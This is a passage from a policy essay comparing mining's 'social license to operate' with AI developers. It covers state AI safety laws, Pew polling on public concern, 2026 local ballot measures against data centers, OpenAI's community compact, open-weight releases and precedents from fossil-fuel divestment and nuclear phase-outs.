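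Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to an outside test before every release and skips it once, while another commits only to "consider" outside tests and never runs any. Only the first has violated its framework, so the law would penalize the developer that did more for safety, unless it also set a minimum for what a framework must contain.

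Anthropic may already have responded to this incentive. Calvin complains that it was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that the framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei again defends this as necessary flexibility. If other developers do the same, their legally binding documents will contain their weakest commitments, and only concern for their reputation will still hold them to the stronger ones.

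Developers also try to influence the laws themselves. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when regulating AI was politically risky. But in 2026, the company shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Mining companies similarly accepted a duty to their neighbors but preferred to define it themselves.

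Investors may add to the legal pressure. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and a listed company that misleads its shareholders about safety can face legal action, as Vale did after the dam collapse at Brumadinho. That is a reason to write accurately about risk, though lawyers may advise writing as little as possible.

Illinois's audits could make the most difference. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as the first any state has required of large frontier developers. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas from 2028 the Illinois law will require the developers it covers to have an auditor. But if the auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a company that promised very little will pass easily.

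## How have the public and host communities responded to AI developers?

Polls show that Americans became much warier of AI in 2023, before developers had published many safety documents, and have stayed wary since. The clearest refusals, however, have come from towns where companies want to build data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Like a mine, a data center occupies a particular place and burdens the people nearby, some of whom have the power to keep it out.

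### What the polls measure

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The center varies the order of the first two answers to avoid favoring either, and its latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

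That survey reached 3,488 adults in June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned, by age.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
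| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The national figure for concern has hardly changed since 2023, and the two-point rise in the past year could be sampling error. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The margin of error is wider for a single age group, but changes this large are unlikely to be chance.

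Some of the 52% of Americans who are "more concerned than excited" might worry about cheating in schools but have no objection to the companies that build the models. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many Americans would deny AI developers a social license.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. It found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

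About six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In Zhang and colleagues' national surveys, confidence in governance was among the beliefs that affected acceptance of mining, so this is a bad sign for developers that hope a new law will reassure people. Part of the distrust may be partisan, since Democrats have become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

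AI use is growing. About half of American adults used chatbots in 2026, compared with a third in 2024, although Pew changed the wording of the question between the two surveys. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Use is therefore weak evidence of acceptance, much like the open gates that one mining manager took for a social license. A student may use a chatbot because everyone else in the class does, and still wish that nobody had built it.

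Americans are also more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

### Forty of 41 ballots

Polls about AI in general don't show how people living near data centers, who bear most of the local burdens, feel about them. In a September 2025 poll cited by Fortune (2025), 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby.

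Voters soon had chances to act on such opinions. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported a measure requiring voter approval for tax increment financing districts of more than $10 million. These districts, which cities have used for data centers, use the extra property tax from new development to help pay for it. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes the measure as the first of its kind and credits a grassroots group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, with getting it on the ballot. By August 11, voters had decided four local measures on data centers, and a majority favored tighter limits each time, according to Ballotpedia (2026), which tracks American elections.

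On November 3, local voters decided 41 more measures in ten states, and 40 of the results went against data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. The measures differed widely in content and legal force.

| Where | What voters decided |
|---|---|
| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | To ban data centers outright |
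| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | To ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts |
| Communities across Illinois | To back moratoriums or restrictions, or to reject measures in favor of data centers, some of them only advisory |
| One community in Wisconsin | To require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million |
| One community in Nevada | Not to allow data centers in an area called the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area |
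| Harwood, North Dakota | Not to require extra review of industrial developments, including data centers |

Harwood was the only exception, and even there the question covered all industry, so voters may have been thinking of other kinds of factory.

In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) counts 13 states rather than ten but describes the same pattern. A co-founder of Conserve Ohio, which campaigned for ten of the Ohio measures and won them all, told Ruddock that several passed with more than 70% of the vote.

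These results overstate how united the country is. A measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody nearby is angry enough to organize, so the 41 places are not a fair sample of American towns. But opposition in Ohio extends well beyond the towns that voted. In a statewide Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, though a temporary ban is easier to support than a permanent one.

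The binding measures also made the license at stake a legal one. Esquel's referendum had no legal force, but a ban written into a town's charter does, and a company can't undo it by funding a clinic or holding a better meeting. The company can still build in the next county, so a local ban may only move the substation and the noise to people who didn't hold a vote.

### Why voters said no

Trapnell reports that voters worried about data centers' demand for water and electricity, the land they occupy, noise from their cooling systems and generators, and strain on the local grid. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concerns about local control and how fast AI infrastructure is expanding. Neither article reports how many voters held each view, so it isn't clear whether Ohioans who voted for a ban cared more about their electric bills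 or about AI.

Voters had already removed politicians from office over electricity prices. Georgia elects the commission that regulates its utilities, and in 2025 Democrats won two of its five seats after a campaign about data centers' effect on bills. In November 2026 they won a third seat and took control for the first time since 1996. Fairness was another concern. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that people in rural Texas had watched officials close schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers. Proving that a site is quiet would not answer this objection, which is about how a community shares gains and losses.

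The AI industry tried to sway voters through campaign spending. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on races around the country, and an affiliate spent heavily in Ohio. Ruddock judges that the spending achieved little. She opposes the data center boom, so she has reason to welcome the industry's defeat, but the results in Ohio support her judgment.

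### OpenAI's compact

AI executives have begun to talk about permission much as mining executives did in the 1990s. At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the industry would lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy unless AI improved things like health and education. He was seeking pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the benefits people get from an activity. Benefits alone may not be enough, since Americans' concern about AI has not fallen as more of them have found a use for it.

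After the November vote, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in a post that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI turns on the charm after voters turned on data centers*). He also acknowledged that data centers had come to stand for wider worries about affordability, corporate power and communities' loss of control over their future.

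OpenAI published a National Community Compact on November 5, two days after the vote. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Sataua and Deutscher, 2026) describes its main promises. Most closely resemble commitments made in mining, but few give anyone the power to enforce them.

| Subject | What OpenAI promises | Closest practice in mining | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
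| Electricity | To pay for its power and the grid upgrades it needs, to protect other customers financially if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project, and to use less power when demand is high | Setting aside money for cleanup before mining starts | A utility regulator, if it makes the terms a condition of service |
| Water | To report how much it uses | Water monitoring, but without residents taking the samples | A water agency, up to the limits in a permit |
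| Noise | To publish projections before construction and commission independent studies | Impact assessment | A town that has its own noise limit |
| Secrecy | Not to make officials sign nondisclosure agreements before they can negotiate, with exceptions for security, trade secrets and other sensitive information | Giving people full information before they decide | Officials, by refusing to sign, or a state that restricts such agreements |
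| Jobs | To say how many jobs it expects each site to create, so that unions and training providers can prepare residents | Promises of local jobs in a negotiated agreement | Nobody, since a forecast is not a promise to hire |
| Reporting | To publish construction plans, a "local compact" for each site and yearly updates, and to name a contact for residents' questions | Regular reports to a joint working group, and a complaints procedure | Residents, if the local compact is a signed contract |

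OpenAI's electricity promise is the most valuable because it is verifiable and deals with a cost that voters complained about. If a new power line for a data center costs $200 million and the utility spreads the cost over a million households, each pays $200 for a line it doesn't need. If OpenAI pays instead, the households owe nothing. If OpenAI cancels the project halfway through, the financial guarantee should stop the utility from billing them.

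The promise on secrecy also matters, because residents can't object to a plan that their own officials have agreed not to discuss. Its effect depends on the exceptions. A company could argue that a site's electricity use is competitively sensitive, since a rival could use it to estimate how many chips the site holds. OpenAI has promised to report electricity use, which limits that argument, but someone outside the company should decide what counts as sensitive.

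A mining agreement is a contract between two parties, whereas OpenAI wrote and published the national compact itself. A town could make the compact much more like a mining agreement by refusing to rezone land until OpenAI signed the local version as a contract with penalties. The communities of the Salar de Atacama also got a technical secretariat to help them oversee the mining company. A small Ohio town would need something similar, since its council is unlikely to employ anyone who can evaluate a noise model.

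OpenAI has asked lawmakers to make some of its promises, including the one on electricity costs, compulsory for the whole industry and to limit nondisclosure agreements. A legal requirement is better than a voluntary pledge, and it would also stop competitors from undercutting a company that pays these costs itself. Deutscher reports that Google pledged on the same day to cover the electricity costs of a $17 billion data center in Wyoming, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in February.

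### A say in how, but not in whether

OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* says that host communities should have "a clear say". According to Sataua, the compact gives residents a say in how OpenAI builds its sites, but none of the promises that Sataua and Deutscher report would let residents decide whether it builds there. Murrey and colleagues criticized the same limit in mining. Ontario Power Generation went much further when it promised not to build a nuclear waste site without the Saugeen Ojibway Nation's agreement.

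OpenAI's promise to give communities a say also covers only future sites that it both owns and operates, which could leave out some of the largest. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in Pike County, Ohio, which is 320 times the 25-megawatt limit that voters set in Sunbury. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI has promised a separate compact for Ohio and a yearly report on hiring, community investment, water and energy, so the neighbors may get similar terms, but only because OpenAI chose to offer them.

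The headline figures in the Pike County announcement can mislead neighbors about what they will gain. OpenAI counts more than $160 million in benefits for the county and the state: $40 million from OpenAI for a community grant fund, $40 million from SB Energy, and up to $84 million in credits for Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. More than half of the total is therefore Codex credit, which goes to about 844,000 students across Ohio, most of whom live too far away to hear the site's fans. The project should create 35,000 construction jobs by 2032 but only 2,500 permanent ones, so a resident who trains as an electrician may have to leave when construction ends.

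Some of the spending goes to host communities. In Effingham County, Georgia, OpenAI says it has committed $80 million beyond its taxes, including $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 students, or about $340 each. Parents will presumably welcome the meals, but they don't reduce noise from generators.

OpenAI also wants people to call the buildings "compute campuses". The brand strategist Allen Adamson told Sataua that "you can't rename your way out of a problem" and that "campus" suggests a university rather than a warehouse.

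OpenAI maintains that it was already working on the compact's pledges before the vote, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*. There is good evidence for this, since the company promised to pay for power in January, in *Stargate Community* (2026), and the August announcement already mentioned a compact for Ohio. But voters in Georgia had punished their utility commissioners before either of those, so even if the later vote didn't prompt the compact, the company was probably responding to public anger all along.

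The compact does not yet count as a constraint, because it has not made a company change or drop a plan that the people affected won't accept. Paying for a power line is a real cost, and it addresses what people objected to. The harder test will be whether OpenAI stays out when a town rejects it without a legal ban.

### Did developers frighten the public themselves?

One explanation for the public's concern about AI is that people believed developers' warnings that it might kill everyone. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's measure of concern was 14 points higher that year than in 2022.

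The timing fits the idea that the warnings raised public concern, but it fits other explanations just as well. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so 2023 was also the year many people first saw how chatbots could affect schoolwork and office jobs. The warnings also reached newspapers worldwide, yet concern is lower in many other countries than in the United States, so something about American life or politics must account for part of the difference.

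Job losses are another source of worry that doesn't depend on talk of extinction. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%. Developers have warned about job losses too, but a graduate who can't find work has reason to worry without those warnings.

The explanation is weakest for data centers. A family that objects to a higher electric bill or a humming generator would also object if the building processed credit card payments instead. Developers' warnings may have made some neighbors less willing to put up with the noise, since people tolerate a nuisance more readily if they think its source is worthwhile. A pollster could measure this effect by describing the same building to two random groups, as an AI data center to one and an ordinary data center to the other, and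 comparing how many people in each would accept it.

Even if the warnings raised concern, that doesn't mean developers should have kept quiet. A company that hid a danger it believed in would probably have lost far more trust once people found out.

### Do safety documents answer these concerns?

Frontier safety frameworks mostly don't address the concerns of host communities. They cover dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. A resident of Urbana who wants to know what will happen to the water supply would not find the answer there, and could believe everything in a developer's risk report and still vote for a ban.

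The safety frameworks come closer to addressing the concerns of the wider public. Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and a framework could reassure them by committing the developer to stop at a stated point. But the frameworks are weakest here, because most developers leave themselves a choice about whether to stop. The frameworks also offer little to the 71% who expect AI to eliminate jobs, since passing every test for dangerous behavior may make a model better suited to replacing workers such as accountants.

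Pew's polls can't show whether publishing safety evidence changes anyone's trust. Concern stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026 while developers published more and more of this evidence. The documents may have had no effect, they may have prevented a rise that other news would have caused, or hardly anyone outside the field may have read them.

An experiment like CSIRO's letters about an imaginary mine would be a better test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a developer's own summary of its safety tests, an outside auditor's summary, or a plain description of the product, then ask how much they trusted the company. The sample would need to be large because CSIRO's letters had only small effects. If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each group would need about 900 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. A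 fourth group should read that an outside body can order the company to switch a model off, to test whether outside control reassures people about AI as it did about Slovic's nuclear plant.

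## Where does the comparison between mining and AI fail?

A town that votes to keep out a data center is still exposed to the effects of models that run elsewhere. If a developer releases a model that helps an amateur make a dangerous virus, the virus could kill people thousands of miles away who have never used the model or heard of the company. *AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) distinguishes the complaint that communities near data centers have too little influence over what companies build from the complaint that a few companies control the most advanced models with little oversight.

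The idea of a social license fits the second complaint badly. Mining companies mostly gave way to neighbors who could see the harm, agree on what they wanted and punish the company for ignoring them. People at risk from a severe failure of an AI model can't easily do any of this themselves. They can act through governments and lenders, and the history of coal and nuclear power suggests that this sometimes works, though slowly.

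### A community of eight billion

The villagers below a copper mine know they are at risk, and most of them have a strong reason to act. Suppose 500 people live below a waste dam that has a 1-in-100 chance each year of collapsing and killing them all. The expected toll is five deaths a year. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI model gives each of the world's 8 billion people a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of being killed by it. The expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year, 16,000 times as many, but each person's risk is a thousandth of a villager's. That is lower than the risk of dying on the road in most countries, and few people would give up their free time to campaign against it.

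The population that a virus might infect is also so large that nobody can negotiate for it. On the Salar de Atacama, by contrast, the indigenous communities' council could sign an agreement with the lithium company and hold it to the terms.

Mining communities never had clear boundaries either, as Bear Creek found in Peru, and companies still had to decide whom to consult. An AI developer could consult doctors' associations, consumer groups and foreign governments. But the developer would be choosing these groups itself, and could choose too narrowly, as the gas company in New South Wales did when it consulted only the landowners it needed.

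Villagers can block the road to a mine, but they cannot cut off an AI model this way. A developer can serve the same model from computers in several countries, so closing one building may only slow it down. A government, however, can order the company to stop. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it changed its privacy practices. That order concerned privacy, not catastrophe, but a similar one could stop a service for other reasons. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the law can keep track of frontier AI development fairly easily because so few companies do it.

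### A release that nobody can recall

The idea that people can withdraw a social license makes sense for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer can add filters, restrict access or switch it off. It makes much less sense once the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers of such models often can't monitor how people use them.

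A regulator can't shut down an AI model whose weights have been published the way it can shut down a mine. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority took action against the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download DeepSeek's published weights and run them at home. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but such an order would not recover every downloaded copy.

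Publishing an AI model's weights cannot be undone. Mining can also do permanent harm, as it did at Juukan Gorge, and a nuclear waste repository is meant to outlast the government that approved it. In such cases people need a right to refuse beforehand, as Eurajoki's council had in Finland. Publishing weights therefore calls for something closer to free, prior and informed consent than to a license that people can withdraw later.

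A developer can preserve some of the public's power to object by releasing a model in stages. It could run the model on its own computers for a year, report what people did with it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. This would reveal misuse that appears quickly, but not dangers that take more than a year to discover.

### A hazard without dust

Neighbors notice when a mine covers their washing with dust. Gunningham and colleagues found that people struggle to organize against a harm they can't detect or trace, and a small chance of catastrophe is very hard to detect because nothing happens in most years.

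Suppose an AI model has either a 1% or a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful citizen thinks the two are equally likely. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 95% at the higher risk (0.99⁵) and 99.95% at the lower. After five such years, the citizen should lower her estimate of the chance that the model has the higher risk from 50% to about 49%. She has learned almost nothing about which risk the model has, even though one is a hundred times the other.

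An outsider who asks an AI company for evidence would run into two obstacles, which the legal scholar Gilad Abiri distinguishes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026). One is complexity, since even experts can't fully explain how a large model reaches its answers. The other is secrecy, since the company may keep its data and methods to itself. A villager who distrusts a mine's water tests can send a sample to another laboratory. An outsider can test a public model in much the same way, but not one that the developer uses only internally.

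Nuclear power is the best evidence that an invisible risk can provoke a public reaction. People can't see or smell radiation, and serious reactor accidents are rare, yet few industries have met more opposition. People learned about the danger from scientists, campaigners and accidents in other countries. But the reaction to an invisible risk depends on whom people trust and which events make the news. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may attract more attention than a laboratory test in which a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen.

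### Users and everyone else

A mining company can offer jobs and compensation to people who live near its mine, so at least some of those who bear the risk also benefit. An AI developer's customers benefit from its models, but a catastrophe could also harm people who get nothing from them. Compensating everyone at risk is impractical, because even $1 billion divided among the 8 billion people a model might endanger would be 12.5 cents each.

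A developer's users are a poor substitute for a host community because, although the developer knows who they are and can ask them what they want, they may want less caution. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Those users had influence over OpenAI and used it to keep a product they liked. People who would have preferred fewer or slower releases lacked that influence because they had no subscription to cancel.

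Refusing to use a product can make it fail if it needs wide use. *Society won't trust A.I. until business earns that trust* (Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills, 2022), an early business argument for a social license for AI, gives the example of the apps that traced people's contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. It attributes the apps' failure in the United States to distrust of how companies and governments would handle personal data. If enough people left an app off their phones, it was useless. But refusing to use a chatbot would not protect someone from a virus that somebody else had designed with one.

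A mining company can find the people it puts at risk and bargain with them, which an AI developer mostly can't do. Both industries separate those who benefit from those at risk. Most people who use copper wire, for example, live nowhere near a mine and will never breathe its dust.

### Ore stays where it is

If villagers turn a mining company away, the copper stays under their valley, and any other company that wants it will have to deal with the same villagers. If the public persuades one AI developer not to build a model, a rival can build something similar in another city or country.

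In older industries too, work refused in one place moves elsewhere. Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues (2020), in *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?*, studied 33 countries from 2000 to 2015, as a growing number of institutions pledged to sell their fossil fuel investments. A country's oil and gas companies raised less capital when it had more of these pledges. But banks in countries with many pledges and strict environmental policy provided more money to oil and gas companies abroad. Similarly, a company that can't open a mine in Argentina may open one in Peru.

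The people of Esquel refused a gold mine, and none was dug beside their town, whatever happened elsewhere. Refusing an AI model offers no such protection from a catastrophe. A country could ban every model whose developer had not proved it safe, and its citizens could still die from a virus made with a model abroad. This is the most serious failure of the comparison, because a community's right to refuse is worth much less when the danger can reach it anyway.

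AI developers have an obvious interest in exaggerating the argument that a rival would go ahead if they stopped, because it gives each of them a reason to carry on. A rival may need months or years to catch up, and that time could be used to improve safeguards. If only a few companies in two or three countries can build the most capable models, an agreement between those countries would cover most of the danger. The argument is weaker when the rival is subject to the same rule.

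### Cutting off the social license for fossil fuels

Climate campaigners faced most of these obstacles before AI's critics did. Carbon dioxide is invisible, it harms people who live far from where it was released, and nobody can blockade the atmosphere. The campaign group 350.org responded by asking universities, churches, pension funds and other institutions to sell their shares in coal, oil and gas companies. *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023) reports that the number of institutions that had joined the movement grew from 181 in 2014 to 1,591 in 2023.

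The divestment campaigners said they wanted to take away the companies' social license. Bill McKibben, who helped to found 350.org, told the National Observer that this was "our original goal" and judged the campaign highly effective at it. Critics such as the climate scholar Mike Hulme objected that whenever one investor sells, another will buy. Yossi Cadan, a campaigner at 350.org, answered in Sierra Club's *Divestment Goes Global* that the campaign aimed to remove the companies' social license more than to reduce their profits.

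Ireland is a good test of whether divestment can matter beyond the shares sold. In 2018 it passed a law requiring its national investment fund to sell its fossil fuel holdings. The fund owned about one in every 200,000 Exxon shares, so the sale could hardly have moved the price. But Becht and colleagues found that shares in the 40 American companies with the largest coal, oil and gas reserves fell 4.1%, or $21 billion, more than the world market would predict in the week around the law's passage. Shares in cement companies and other heavy emitters also fell, though Ireland was not divesting from them. Becht and colleagues conclude that investors took the law as a sign of stricter climate policy to come.

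The fall in oil shares when Ireland's law passed is weaker evidence than it looks. The price of Brent crude had fallen by almost 7% the day before, after Libya said it would reopen its oil ports. A calculation that adjusts only for the world stock market would wrongly include the effect of that drop in its estimate of the law's effect. Oil shares had also fallen in January 2017, after the first parliamentary vote for the law, but that makes only two events. The later change in Irish policy is more certain. A 2021 law set binding carbon budgets and ended new licenses for oil and gas exploration, though the same public concern may have produced both laws.

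Lenders seem to have had a clearer effect than shareholders. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, examined banks that had promised to limit their business with coal companies and had previously supplied about 60% of the industry's debt financing. Coal companies had chosen their banks before the policies existed, so Green and Vallee could compare companies whose banks later became strict with others in the same country whose banks did not. A company with one standard deviation more exposure to the policies issued 20% less debt a year, and its power plants were more likely to close. The finance chief of Australia's Whitehaven Coal described its banks as very supportive in 2020, but by 2023 he said it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

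Green and Vallee's draft estimated that bank exit policies prevented one gigaton of carbon dioxide emissions between 2015 and 2021. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowers the estimate to 0.62 gigatons.

Such policies don't always work. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied earlier promises by banks to limit lending to companies that remove mountaintops to mine coal. On average, neither lending nor mining changed much, and the researchers suspect that the banks wanted to look greener. Large banks and those under media pressure did more. Green and Vallee think that exit works best against companies that need to borrow a lot and can't easily find another lender, which describes coal companies much better than profitable oil companies.

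The University of Edinburgh Business School (2021) found that oil and gas financing had risen by more than 8% a year since the divestment movement began in 2008. Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), an annual report by campaigners, finds that the world's 65 largest banks committed $906 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, $64 billion more than the year before, even though 26 of them cut back. DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Financing Surged to $906 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the banks' own climate alliance collapsed that October, so bankers can evidently withdraw their disapproval of an industry.

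The campaign also influenced public opinion less than its founders hoped. When researchers told people in the United States, India and South Africa about it, support for climate policies barely changed. A dispersed public can therefore turn against an industry, but its disapproval affects companies mainly when someone they depend on, such as a bank, acts on it.

AI developers, like coal companies, need enormous sums for equipment, so a similar campaign could hurt them. But they can also raise money from shareholders and from profitable technology companies that want a stake in AI, so they could more easily replace a bank that refused to lend. A general loss of confidence might constrain them more. According to Pandey's *AI's four colliding crises* (2026), safety scares, political setbacks, financial turmoil and leadership scandals had hit the industry together by November 2026.

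### Countries that gave up nuclear power

National exits from nuclear power are stronger evidence that a dispersed public can withdraw acceptance, because whole countries closed reactors or never opened them.

Austria had finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf by November 1978, when it held a referendum on whether to open it. About 50.5% of voters said no, and the plant never opened. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. Most of the people who voted no lived too far away to block the plant's gates, but their votes counted as much as those of people who lived nearby.

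Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut its last reactors by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, about 94% of those who voted rejected the idea.

Germany gave up nuclear power without a referendum. Decades of protest had made it unpopular, and in 2000 the government agreed with the power companies to phase it out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after Fukushima and closed eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011. The last three shut in April 2023. The companies lost their plants because the public no longer accepted nuclear power, but their valid permits still entitled them to compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

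These exits had drawbacks that campaigners tended to play down. Germany burned more coal than it would have if the reactors had kept running, and people died from the extra air pollution. Germany also remained exposed to accidents in France and other neighboring countries that kept their reactors. Exits can also be reversed, as in May 2025, when Belgium's parliament repealed the phase-out it had passed in 2003.

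Nuclear accidents abroad turned opinion into policy in Italy and Germany. Fukushima frightened Germans without contaminating Germany, so they could learn from it with little harm to themselves. The public may not get such a warning about AI. If the first very serious AI accident spread worldwide, no country would be unaffected, and voters could not calmly learn from it at a distance. Smaller accidents might provide the warning, as long as developers report them and people believe they are related to the larger danger.

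### Taking the idea to technology companies

Academics began applying the social license to technology companies before the recent arguments over AI. Some early work was about businesses such as Uber, which could have permission to operate and still lose the public's support. *Big Tech Corporations and AI* (Capasso and Umbrello, 2023) applied the mining literature most fully. It used Thomson and Boutilier's model of the levels of acceptance, but replaced the host community with users and networks of other stakeholders.

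Capasso and Umbrello argue that technology companies need a social license because they increasingly provide services the public depends on, such as health advice. A company might earn one by talking regularly to its users, working with governments and civil society groups, and publishing commitments that charities or other outsiders monitor. Capasso and Umbrello regard this partly as self-regulation that would help companies stay ahead of legislation.

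Most of this advice is sensible, but it leaves out that mining companies listened to their neighbors because ignoring them was costly. Capasso and Umbrello say that a technology company risks losing its social license, but they don't identify anyone who could take it away as villagers can by blockading a mine. They also note research suggesting that users who rely on these companies tend to oppose regulating them, which makes users a poor substitute for the villagers.

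Abiri starts from theories of legitimacy rather than from mining. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* separates whether a system pursues the right goals and behaves safely (alignment) from whether people accept the power behind it as rightful (legitimacy). Even if a model did exactly what it should, people could still object that they had no say in who decides what it should do. Abiri's main example is social media. It gave people new ways to speak and organize, yet many came to resent a few companies for setting the rules.

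Abiri proposes three principles:

- **Integration.** Institutions that people already regard as authoritative, such as legislatures, should make the important rules for AI.
- **Familiarity.** Officials and companies should explain the rules in forms that people know how to read, and keep them stable enough to learn.
- **Contestation.** People should be able to challenge a decision before someone impartial, and sometimes win.

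A developer's safety framework does some of this, since it is at least a published set of rules. Abiri thinks legal-looking rules can make power seem more acceptable, and cites research in China in which the mere appearance of legality made people see even online censorship as more legitimate, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri uses this research to warn against "legitimacy-washing", in which a company publishes rules that don't constrain it. A safety document could therefore reassure people without making them safer.

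The third principle suits everyday decisions better than catastrophes. A person whose benefits claim an algorithm has rejected can appeal and get her money, but no appeal can undo an engineered pandemic. For such dangers, people need a chance to object before the developer releases the system, and they need access to evidence that the developer would probably rather keep private.

Legitimacy can't replace alignment. Even if citizens wrote excellent rules for a model and approved them by a large majority, the model might still break them, because nobody yet knows how to make a model follow its rules reliably.

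### Who could refuse on the public's behalf?

If people can't refuse an AI model directly, someone else would have to be able to refuse it for them. Each of four arrangements could provide something that a company's own document cannot.

| Substitute for community consent | What it adds | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Penalties, and rules that also bind a developer's rivals | The EU's AI Act; state laws in California, New York and Illinois |
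| Referendum | A yes or no from everyone entitled to vote | Nuclear power in Austria and Italy; data centers in American towns |
| Citizens' assembly | The considered views of people the company did not choose | Abortion in Ireland; AI in Belgium, as advice only |
| Independent auditor with power to refuse | Someone with expertise who can stop the activity | New medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants |

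Legislation deals best with the problem of competition between developers. If a law requires every developer in a country to pass the same test, a careful developer no longer loses customers there to a reckless one. Voters can also remove the politicians who wrote the law. But most Americans doubt that their government will regulate AI effectively, and a national law applies only within its borders. IHRB therefore calls for shared international safety standards and independent audits, while acknowledging that international efforts are at an early stage and struggle to keep up with the technology.

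A referendum has the clearest authority, but voters can't decide on every model update. They could vote on a lasting rule, such as whether developers may publish the weights of models above a certain level of danger. The electorate and the turnout threshold also have to be fair. Facebook used to let users vote on some policies. In the last vote, in December 2012, nearly nine in ten of about 670,000 voters opposed the company's proposed changes. Facebook had promised to follow the result only if 30% of its roughly one billion users voted, so it made the changes anyway. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) blames low turnout for the failure of this system, but a threshold of about 300 million votes made failure very likely.

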